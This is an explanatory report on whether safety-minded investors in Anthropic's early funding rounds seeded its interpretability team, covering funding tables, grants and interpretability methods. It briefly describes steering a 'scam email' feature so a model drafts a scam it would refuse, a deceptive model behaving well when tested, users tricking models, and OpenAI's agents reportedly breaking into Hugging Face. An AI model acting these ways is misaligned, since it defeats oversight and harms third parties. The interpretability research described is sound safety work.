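# Safety-motivated investors in Anthropic and its interpretability team: philanthropy or commercial funding?

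## The team and the money behind it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in early 2021. It has since built one of the best-known corporate teams in interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

Anthropic raised its early capital, $704 million, in two rounds in 2021 and 2022. Much of it came from people who said they feared advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second. The investors all bought shares rather than making grants, but several were also donors. This is why people who think about funding AI safety disagree over what the interpretability team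 proves. Some count its work as research that philanthropy paid for before anyone else would. Others see a company that does research for its own reasons and pays for it with investors' money, as companies usually do.

### What interpretability is

Engineers write a procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters, until the outputs come out right. The finished network may translate text better than any program a person has written by hand, but the engineers cannot say how it does so. Chris Olah, the researcher around whom Anthropic's interpretability team formed, has worked on this problem for most of his career. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (Wiblin and Olah, 2021), he compared neural networks to an alien organism that lands on Earth with such abilities. He said biologists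 would fight each other for the right to study it, and he thought neural networks deserved the same curiosity.

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. That result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when it is high. A single neuron in an image network sometimes comes close to representing one thing, but this is mostly not the case in language models. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that the model spreads each concept over many neurons, which also help represent other concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that match something a person can name. Anthropic's team found them with dictionary learning, an older machine learning method that picks out patterns that recur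 across many different contexts. A few active features can then describe an internal state that would otherwise be a long list of neuron activations with no clear meaning.

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to a photograph of it. This showed only a correlation, so the researchers turned the feature up artificially and asked the model about its physical form. The model's usual answer is that it has none. With the feature turned up, its answer was that it was the bridge, and the bridge came up in answers to almost any other question too. This showed that the feature helped cause the model's output.

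The researchers used the same method on a second feature, which was active when the model read scam emails. When they turned it up far enough, the model drafted a scam email when asked, though its training would normally have led it to refuse. This is roughly why people worried about AI care about the field. If researchers could reliably find the features behind deception, a developer would have something to check besides the model's own answers.

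Anthropic wrote that the features it had found were a small subset of what the model had learned, and that finding them all with the methods of 2024 would take far more computing than training the model had. A list of features also doesn't show how the model uses them. To learn that, researchers need to find the circuits, the connections through which features feed into one another. The work continues on newer models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interpretability research on a small network needs a few people and some patience, but on a commercial model it also needs access to that model and a great deal of computing, which raises the cost.

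### How the team came together

The first outside money was small. In 2012 Olah, who had dropped out of university in Canada, won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to work on whatever they liked for two years. Mint, in an October 2026 profile of Anthropic's founders, describes the money as the start of his independent research on neural networks. But in a second interview, Wiblin and Olah (2021), *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said he spent about the first year on 3D printers. He switched to neural networks after Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on them, tried out the material in a seminar series in Toronto. Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year.

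The fellowship paid for perhaps a year of self-directed work on machine learning. Olah thought the money mattered less than the effect on the adults in his life, who had opposed his plans but dropped their opposition once a third party had backed him. Nothing in his account suggests that the people who chose him had interpretability, or even AI, in mind. It is a fair example of a grant to a person that led to valuable work in a field its funders had not chosen.

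In 2012 or 2013, Olah had dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and now Anthropic's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Amodei knew Karnofsky because he was giving GiveWell an imprudent share of his student stipend. Olah pitched his 3D-printing project, and Karnofsky told him that it did not look valuable but would teach him useful skills. By Olah's account, Karnofsky did not steer him towards machine learning. The dinner is evidence that Anthropic's founders had ties to safety-minded donors some eight years before the company existed, but not that donors paid for interpretability in those years.

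Google paid instead. After Olah gave a talk there, Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, took him on as an intern at Google Brain, the company's research group for neural networks. The internship lasted two years and then became a job. Accounts differ on how long he stayed at Google in total. Mint says three years, Rob Wiblin's introduction to the interview says four, and Olah guessed "five-ish". Four fits best with a fellowship that began in 2012 and a move to OpenAI in 2018.

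Google Brain had about 30 people at first. Olah remembered very few researchers anywhere who were asking what went on inside neural networks. His best-known project there was DeepDream, in 2015, which grew out of a discovery by his colleague Alex Mordvintsev. The method changes an input image step by step so that the neurons in a chosen layer fire more strongly, producing hallucinatory pictures full of dogs and odd colours. Olah later regretted the attention a little, because it came before anyone understood what they had found. He and his collaborators refined the idea into feature visualisation, a tool for seeing what a given part of a network responds to.

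By 2018 he had a definite research plan and wanted a group to carry it out and share results openly as they came. He, his manager and Dean agreed, apparently amicably, that Google was probably the wrong place for the work. He moved to OpenAI and founded its Clarity team.

That team wrote the "Circuits" articles, which set out the programme that Anthropic later took up, and published them in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found. The first, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Goh, Petrov, Carter and colleagues (March 2020), argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. The full collection, *Thread: Circuits*, by Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), has nine authors, so this was already a group effort.

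*Curve Detectors*, an article about neurons that respond to curves, is a good example of the team's method. Researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features, and the team deliberately chose a simple test case that it had found in every vision model it had explored in detail. The standard of proof was high, and Olah said that the group understood some pieces of a network well enough to write the weights by hand.

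In March 2021, another article reported more abstract neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI image model. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

Olah left OpenAI with several colleagues in December 2020 to help start Anthropic. In 2021 he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He was optimistic about closing this gap, and he also called the research programme a big bet that most other people were not making. An investor in 2021 could see a published method, a recognised leader and some striking results on image networks, but no one had yet shown that any of it would work on a model of commercial size.

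The investors knew about the programme. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed circuit-based interpretability and multimodal neurons (the CLIP work) among its staff's earlier work. The idea and its first years of development had therefore already been paid for, mainly by Google and OpenAI, so the early capital can only have funded the next stage, the team inside Anthropic.

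### The early rounds

The table gives Anthropic's funding up to the middle of 2023. Dates are those of the announcements.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, "and others" |
| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
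| Early 2023 | Investment by Google | No published sum | Google | None |
| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | Spark Capital | Google "and others" |

Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Ellison and Singh were close colleagues of Bankman-Fried. Ellison ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) lists the same Series B investors as Anthropic does. The details of the Series C come from an October 2026 history of the company's funding in Financial Express.

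Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor in its Series A announcement but not in its Series B announcement. The Series A list ends in "and others", while the Series B list does not. This suggests, but does not prove, that he did not invest in the Series B, since companies can leave investors out of a press release. A claim that he did invest would need other evidence.

Neither of the two early investor lists includes a venture capital firm. Every investor Anthropic named in the Series B had either been in the Series A or worked with Bankman-Fried. The first round led by a venture firm was the Series C, two months after Anthropic had released Claude and begun to look like an ordinary software business. The lists do not establish that conventional investors had turned the company down before then, since Anthropic may have preferred investors who shared its outlook, and the unnamed "others"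 of 2021 could include venture firms.

Both announcements mention interpretability as a purpose of the funding. In 2021 Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research towards large systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". In 2022, when it had about 40 employees, Anthropic reported progress in reverse engineering small language models and planned to spend the new money on large-scale experimental infrastructure. It did not say in either announcement how much would go to interpretability.

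### FTX's share, and a common mistake about it

One investor outweighs all the rest. FTX put in $500 million, according to the court filing that Protos' *Anthropic gamble could save FTX customers from total ruin* describes, and the sum makes the arithmetic short:

- $500 million out of the Series B's $580 million is 86%.
- $500 million out of the early capital of $704 million is 71%.

The 86% figure is correct only if Anthropic's headline total for the Series B includes FTX's money. Anthropic has published no breakdown, but the assumption seems safe because FTX's entire $500 million investment converted into Series B preferred shares (44,539,240 shares at $11.2261 each). The other Series B investors would have contributed the remaining $80 million.

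FTX invested in Anthropic on 5 October 2021, more than four months after the company announced its first round, the Series A, and more than six months before it announced the Series B. People often write that FTX took part in the first round, but its $500 million investment could not have been part of a $124 million round. The mistake is understandable, because reports from FTX's bankruptcy, such as The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, correctly date the purchase to 2021, and a reader who looks up Anthropic's rounds finds only one for that year.

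The mistake matters for the team's history because Anthropic started operating, hired its first researchers and began its interpretability work before any money came from FTX. The credit due to outside investors for those first months belongs to Tallinn and the others in the Series A.

### How much of the money was safety-motivated

The published record on this is limited. In this report, a safety-motivated investor is someone who says they buy shares in an AI company at least partly to make AI less dangerous. Tallinn and Moskovitz fit this definition, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research presumably does too, given its name. It is harder to say whether McClave and Schmidt do, and Anthropic did not identify the "others".

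No one has published how much each Series A investor put in. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in an Estonian business newspaper, reports that the round valued Anthropic at $623 million. The investors together therefore bought about a fifth of the company if that value includes the new money, or about a sixth if it does not. The size of Tallinn's holding after the round is not public, and he told the paper only that later rounds had diluted it a good deal. Tallinn led the round, and lead investors usually put in the most, so his investment was probably the largest, but its size can't be estimated because the number of other investors is unknown.

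The safety-motivated share of the Series A can therefore be anywhere from just above zero to the full $124 million. The share of all the early capital also depends on how one counts FTX's investment. Bankman-Fried said that he cared about risks from AI. If that is enough to count the investment as safety-motivated, then between 71% and 100% of the early capital was, and the gaps in the record hardly matter. If it is not enough, because of doubts about his motives or because the money turned out to belong to FTX's customers, then the share is at most 29%, or $204 million, and could be much smaller. The Series A is 18% of the early capital, so even a complete list of who paid what in 2021 would change the result less than the decision about how to count FTX.

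Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, when it filed to list its shares, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The early capital is half of one per cent of that. Any importance it had comes from its timing, since in 2021 Anthropic had no product to sell and the research programme's leader called the programme a bet.

### What a donor would want to know

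Whether Anthropic's interpretability team is a success that philanthropy seeded or evidence that companies lead the field matters to anyone with money to give. Suppose a donor has $10 million and wants more interpretability research. She can make a grant to a university group or a nonprofit, which will spend it on salaries and computing, and she won't get the money back. Or she can buy shares in a company that promises to do such research. The company's managers then decide how much of her money goes to that research, and much of the rest will probably go into building stronger models, but her shares may one day be worth more than she paid and could fund other grants.

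Anthropic is the obvious precedent for buying the shares. If its interpretability team exists because safety-motivated people funded it when ordinary investors would not, she has a good case for doing the same with the next similar company. But if ordinary investors would have provided the money, or if Anthropic would have built the team anyway because it helps sell Claude, her shares would add little to the research, and her $10 million would do more for work that no company wants to fund.

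## The view that philanthropy seeded the team

A donor who takes Anthropic as a precedent is relying on the historical claim that people who wanted to make AI safer paid for the interpretability team before anyone else would, and that commercial funding took over once the work was under way. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so one has to assemble it from parts that different people have stated and consider how its holders would fill the gaps.

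### Who makes the claim

The blogger Scott Alexander has come closest to stating this view in full. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. His November 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, lists "the foundations of AI interpretability" among the movement's accomplishments. He counted anything that effective altruists had either funded or done themselves.

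He based his claim about interpretability on who did the work, explaining in a footnote that he recognised four members of Anthropic's interpretability team, including Olah, as effective altruists. In a different footnote, he named Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Tallinn as original investors to support a separate claim that the movement had helped to found Anthropic. He didn't link their investment to the interpretability work. He was also defending a movement under attack and admitted to lumping it together with related movements, so his list is probably somewhat generous.

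Journalists sometimes conflate investing with giving. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) profiles Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It lists AI safety initiatives the couple have funded, including both a $1 million grant to the Future of Life Institute and their transfer of a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

Seeding claims have been made in full only for smaller projects. In 2026 Manifund, a platform that gives people with specialist knowledge a budget to hand out as grants, made one about Neuronpedia, which makes open-source interpretability tools. Two of Manifund's grantmakers gave Neuronpedia $2,500 in July 2023, its first funding. They gave another $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later collaborated with Neuronpedia. Four other funders have since supported Neuronpedia, and according to Manifund both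 Google DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools. Manifund was raising money when it wrote this and had picked out its best results. Still, people who credit donors with Anthropic's team need the same kind of account, one that identifies the early grants and traces what followed from them.

### What would count as seeding

A funder has seeded a piece of work successfully if four things are true:

1. The funder paid early, before anyone could be confident that the work would succeed.
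2. The funder's motive was the public good.
3. Nobody else was ready to pay.
4. Others later took over the cost.

Someone who buys into a start-up early to get rich meets only the first of these conditions. A donor who pays for research that a company was about to fund anyway has mostly saved the company some money. If nobody ever takes over the funding, the donor has become a permanent sponsor, which may be admirable but isn't seeding. Manifund's own example is a little weak here, because most of the funders who followed it were donors too.

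### How the early capital measures up

The timing supports this view. When Tallinn led the Series A in May 2021, Anthropic had no product. That same year, Olah wrote in an overview of the research for potential grant applicants that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. The closest case was InceptionV1, an image classifier, where researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons. Even people who worried about AI had only recently warmed to interpretability. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to Olah's text, reported significantly more optimism about it than four years earlier and credited Olah with championing it.

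But Google and OpenAI had already employed Olah for a total of about six years, so the investors were not the first to fund his work. People who hold this view must mean that the investors' money came early for a team studying language models inside a new company.

The best evidence of the investors' motive is what they did with their other money. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, made a $30 million grant because of AI risk in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. In a 2023 CNBC interview that Newsio reposted, Moskovitz also described AI as a big risk that he spent a lot of time thinking about, but this is weaker evidence because any investor could say that two years after buying the shares.

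At least one buyer, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, was a nonprofit using its own assets, however one treats the legal difference between a share and a grant. It was founded in Switzerland in 2019, and EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* puts its assets at around $200 million in July 2022, when it took that name. In the month of the Series A, it also committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. It has since been renamed again, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists both of Anthropic's early rounds among its past investments.

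FTX's money is the weak point in this view. A careful proponent would exclude it and rely on the other $204 million at most, but that would leave much of the team's second year without philanthropic funding.

It is harder to tell whether anyone else was ready to fund Anthropic. Tallinn would gain most from saying that nobody was, but in an online discussion of his investment he wrote that the founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere. He thought they came to him because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in the company's initial strategy. He also thought it plausible that being able to point to sympathetic investors had helped the company recruit its first staff, but he wasn't sure.

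This suggests a better version of the seeding view's third condition, that nobody else was ready to pay on the founders' terms. Money may have been plentiful in 2021, but few investors may have been willing to leave a research company alone. Amodei said at the Series A that he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", and an impatient investor might have questioned interpretability because it had no product attached and had so far worked only on small pieces of networks. This version rests on one investor's guess about what the founders wanted and on the assumption that venture capitalists would have interfered.

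Funders can estimate what would have happened without their money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advises Good Ventures, once supported a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, connected with Olah's journal Distill. Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* reproduces the grantmaker's estimate that, without its money, the prize had a 60% chance of going ahead at the same quality, a 30% chance of going ahead at lower quality and a 10% chance of not happening. None of the people who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 seems to have published a similar estimate.

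Other investors later took over the cost. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, invested in the Series C in May 2023, led the Series D and joined the Series E, in which Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The Series E alone raised about five times the early capital.

The later investors seem to have taken on the cost of interpretability research because it came with a business they wanted to own. That is odd, because donors usually expect early results to persuade later funders. Olah suggested to grant applicants that fully reverse engineering one network might make society "much more willing to invest in this kind of reverse engineering". But when Menlo announced its part in the Series E, it wrote about the thousands of developers and the Fortune 500 companies using Anthropic's models. A holder of the view can answer that the later investors still paid for the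 research, which is all the fourth condition requires as stated.

### What Anthropic said the money was for

The argument so far is about Anthropic as a whole. Supporters of the view can extend it to the interpretability team by citing what Anthropic said publicly when it raised the money.

In its Series A announcement, Anthropic named three research aims: making large models more reliable, developing "the techniques and tools to make them more interpretable", and building human feedback more tightly into how it developed and deployed them. The company did little except research at the time, so an investor who cared about interpretability had good reason to think that the money would pay for some interpretability research.

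The link is looser in the $580 million Series B, which was meant for experimental infrastructure. Anthropic mentioned interpretability as work already under way, including a first understanding of where the pattern-matching behaviour of large language models comes from. In the longer term, it wanted tools for looking inside its models so that it could be confident their safeguards worked. An investor could tell from this that the research would continue, but not that any specific share of the money would go to it.

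The obvious objection is that Anthropic could have spent the whole Series A on computing for training bigger models without breaking any promise in its press release. The word "interpretable" is also easy to include in a list of good qualities.

Requiring a binding promise would be too strict, because much ordinary philanthropy would fail that test. Donors often give general support, which the recipient can spend as it likes, and they still count as having funded its work. Anthropic's later results are also partial evidence that it meant what it said. Eleven months after announcing the Series A, it reported interpretability results on language models, so it had spent something on the work in between.

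The announcements are good evidence of what Anthropic intended, but neither point shows how much of the early capital went to interpretability. If the share was very small, the investors seeded the team only in the sense that any company's shareholders fund its minor projects.

### The grants that donors made directly

Donors who cared about AI safety also made conventional grants, which are a useful comparison because nobody doubts that they were philanthropy.

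The largest grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended over AI risk by 2017 went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Good Ventures records it as $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years from 2017. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He held the seat until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, because it thought working closely with OpenAI would achieve more than supporting any particular line of research. It did not mention interpretability among its reasons.

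Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, the year after the grant. The later payments must have overlapped with the early work of his Clarity team, whose first Circuits article came out in March 2020, just as the grant's three years ended. But the grant doesn't count as seeding because it fails the third condition. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, and was comfortable with its own share of the funding for that reason. If the grant helped interpretability, it did so by luck, much as Olah's Thiel Fellowship had.

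The grant does show how close the donors were to the people who later ran Anthropic. At the time, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant's page. Supporters of the seeding view can argue that Moskovitz had been backing some of these people for four years before he bought shares in their company, though sceptics can argue that the donors were too close to them to judge them impartially.

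In 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* listed interpretability as one of four areas, and applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over two years. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part. He asked for work on finding new features and circuits, on scaling the method to larger models, and on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers were working on the same problems. In this case the donors got the ideas from the company's team, and they asked for proposals only after the Series A had closed. A second call in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, included such work under the heading of model transparency.

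The table lists seven Open Philanthropy grants whose title or purpose mentions interpretability. The records are on the Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures websites, or on Longterm Wiki, which copies them. The largest grant, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, covers two years of research.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Record |
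|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | Research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | $1,000,000 | January 2024 | Longterm Wiki |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Research led by Atticus Geiger, course materials, mentoring | $737,000 | September 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability methods that work on any kind of model | $230,000 | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
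| Northeastern University | Mechanistic interpretability research | $116,072 | September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | Alex Tamkin's project on a more interpretable network design | $100,000 | March 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
| Neel Nanda | Independent research | $70,000 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Sincxpress Education | An online course | $30,000 | March 2025 | Good Ventures |

These come to about $2.3 million. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records another $1.56 million in January 2025 for Timaeus, a group that studies how training data and network design determine the way a model generalises, which may or may not count as interpretability. Including Timaeus brings the total to $3.8 million, and adding the OpenAI grant brings it to about $34 million, just under 5% of the early capital.

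The list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy published the winners of its 2021 call separately, and some groups with broader aims use general grants for interpretability research. But even if the true figure were ten times the $3.8 million, it would be $38 million, or between 5% and 6% of the early capital. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy's whole programme on AI risk had given a little over $300 million in more than 170 grants, which is less than half of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

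Grants have since become much larger. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts that team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. In 2026 the same funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its largest AI safety grant, and it is more than Anthropic's Series A. It isn't an interpretability grant, though Timaeus has merged into Resolution. In 2021, an interpretability researcher who answered Open Philanthropy's call could normally expect $1 million at most, which would have covered little of the cost of training and studying a large language model. The best practical argument for buying the shares is probably that donors who wanted the research done on big models could get it from a company sooner than their own grant programmes could have paid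 for it.

Comparing the $704 million in early capital with the $3.8 million in listed grants, which excludes OpenAI's, overstates the investors' contribution to interpretability, because the early capital paid for everything Anthropic did. It is fairer to count only the part spent on interpretability. To match those grants, Anthropic would have had to spend about 0.5% of its early capital on the team, or between 5% and 6% if the list includes only a tenth of the grants.

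## The view that the team shows commercial leadership

Companies now run most of the best-known interpretability research, as they do most other work in AI. The rival view is that Anthropic's team is another corporate laboratory, and that Anthropic's early investors bought shares in a company that then did the research it wanted to do.

"Leading" a field can mean paying for the work, deciding what to study, or doing the research, and different groups often do each. When a foundation funds a university laboratory, for example, it pays for the research but does none of it, and the professor usually picks the questions. The view is most convincing if companies do all three, and there is a good case that they do.

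Venture investors have come closest to stating this view. 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, a press release from August 2024, announced the first funding of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. In it, Nnamdi Iregbulem of the venture firm Lightspeed said his firm was backing Goodfire to lead "this critical layer of the AI stack". Investors tend to praise companies they have just funded, but Lightspeed also invested in both of Goodfire's later rounds.

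### Who pays

Companies paid for Olah's research before Anthropic existed, and they still do. Anthropic's team presumably draws on the company's general budget, and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows where that budget comes from. The table starts from the revenue and operating losses that Financial Express took from the prospectus, which add up to the operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
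|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $3.37 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $16.98 billion | 96% |

In 2024 Anthropic needed outside money for almost 90% of its costs. By the first half of 2026, revenue from customers covered nearly all of them. At the rate Anthropic was spending in that half-year, all the early capital would have lasted about a week.

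Ordinary investors have also put money into Anthropic on the understanding that some of it would go to interpretability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 Series E announcement, in which the company promised to "deepen its research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment". Supporters of the seeding view rely on very similar wording from 2021. If that wording is evidence that Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for interpretability, the 2025 wording is equally good evidence that venture firms did.

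### Who decides what to study

Olah had a research programme before he had investors. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the founders made interpretability a central part of Anthropic's direction from the start and chose to focus it on language models. Nothing on record shows an investor choosing a research question, asking for a particular result or stopping a project.

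The founders intend to keep it that way. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the share classes in the prospectus. A company made up of the seven co-founders, including Olah, will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Most of the strategic partners' shares carry no votes. These rules apply after Anthropic lists, so they don't show how much power an investor had in 2021, but they leave future shareholders little chance to redirect the research.

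Companies also influence what people outside them study. Olah, for example, wrote part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explained the field's methods to outsiders with a list that Scott Alexander had loosely based on another writer's. That writer had followed the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports how it tested the model.

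All of this shows that people inside companies make the decisions, but not that they make them for commercial reasons. Olah had settled on his programme by 2018, and nothing suggests that he chose it for its commercial potential.

### Who does the work

In his 2025 essay, Amodei listed interpretability teams at several large AI companies, along with a few specialist companies, nonprofits, academics and independent researchers. He thought far too few academics and independents were involved, although much of the work needs little computing power. Anthropic's own team studies the models the company sells. Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team that Tom McGrath founded before he left to co-found Goodfire. OpenAI continued its interpretability research after Olah left.

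A dispute in October 2026 gives a fair picture of where the researchers work. Nick Cammarata, the first-named author of OpenAI's Circuits collection, is now at Goodfire. On 15 October he published an essay claiming that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that fires for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken neurons like this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks this one detects pointed things, because it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann or a snail.

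In 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since it may do something else in combination with other neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quoted overjoyed OpenAI employees and reported that interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. He also warned that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing.

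Whoever is right, Cammarata, Nanda and the OpenAI enthusiasts all worked for companies. It would be hard to describe that month's argument without those three employers, although a newspaper's choice of whom to quote is a poor measure of who works in the field.

### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Goodfire is the best evidence that investors without a stake in a big AI laboratory will fund this research. The table's information on the first round comes from the 01net release, on the second from Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and on the third from its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

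| Date | Round | Amount | Lead | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

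The rounds total $207 million, more than 50 times the $3.8 million in Open Philanthropy's listed interpretability grants, though that list is incomplete. The last round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

Goodfire sells software and research. Its current product, Silico, gives a customer's engineers an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on their model, along with tools to look inside it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, businesses pay $1,000 a month per user. A project staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures, so one contract can match the $1 million that Open Philanthropy gave Harvard for two years of research.

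Some customers want interpretability to improve their products. Goodfire reports that using it during training halved the rate at which one language model made things up. Other customers want to find out what a scientific model has learned. Goodfire reports finding a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. Both results are Goodfire's own claims. Its funding announcements don't give revenue, so the $207 million reflects investors' hopes for future sales.

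The strongest sign of demand came from OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays more of that report, including that a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for over $5 billion or making some other commercial deal. The companies never agreed on a sale, because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

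That reasoning is strongly commercial. OpenAI also considered paying about seven times Anthropic's early capital for Goodfire, a company a little over two years old. It settled for a partnership, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors.

### Amodei's reasons

One can establish who pays for the work, who makes the decisions and who does the work without knowing a company's motives. Amodei has given the fullest account of Anthropic's reasons, and most of them concern safety.

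He starts from the fact that nobody designs what goes on inside a model, so engineers can't predict what it will do or rule out the worst behavior. Deception is especially hard to detect, because a deceptive model would behave well when tested. Asking it about its intentions would be a bit like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Misuse is also hard to prevent, because users keep finding ways to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and a developer can only find each trick by trying it. Someone who could see what the model knew might be able to block all such tricks.

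Amodei's second argument is that interpretability could easily come too late. He thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was confident that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan, reliably finding problems in even very advanced models. He therefore wanted companies and academics to do more of the research, governments to require companies to publish their safety practices, and the United States to restrict chip exports to China. The export restrictions might give democracies a lead of a year or two, which they could use to let interpretability research catch up. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

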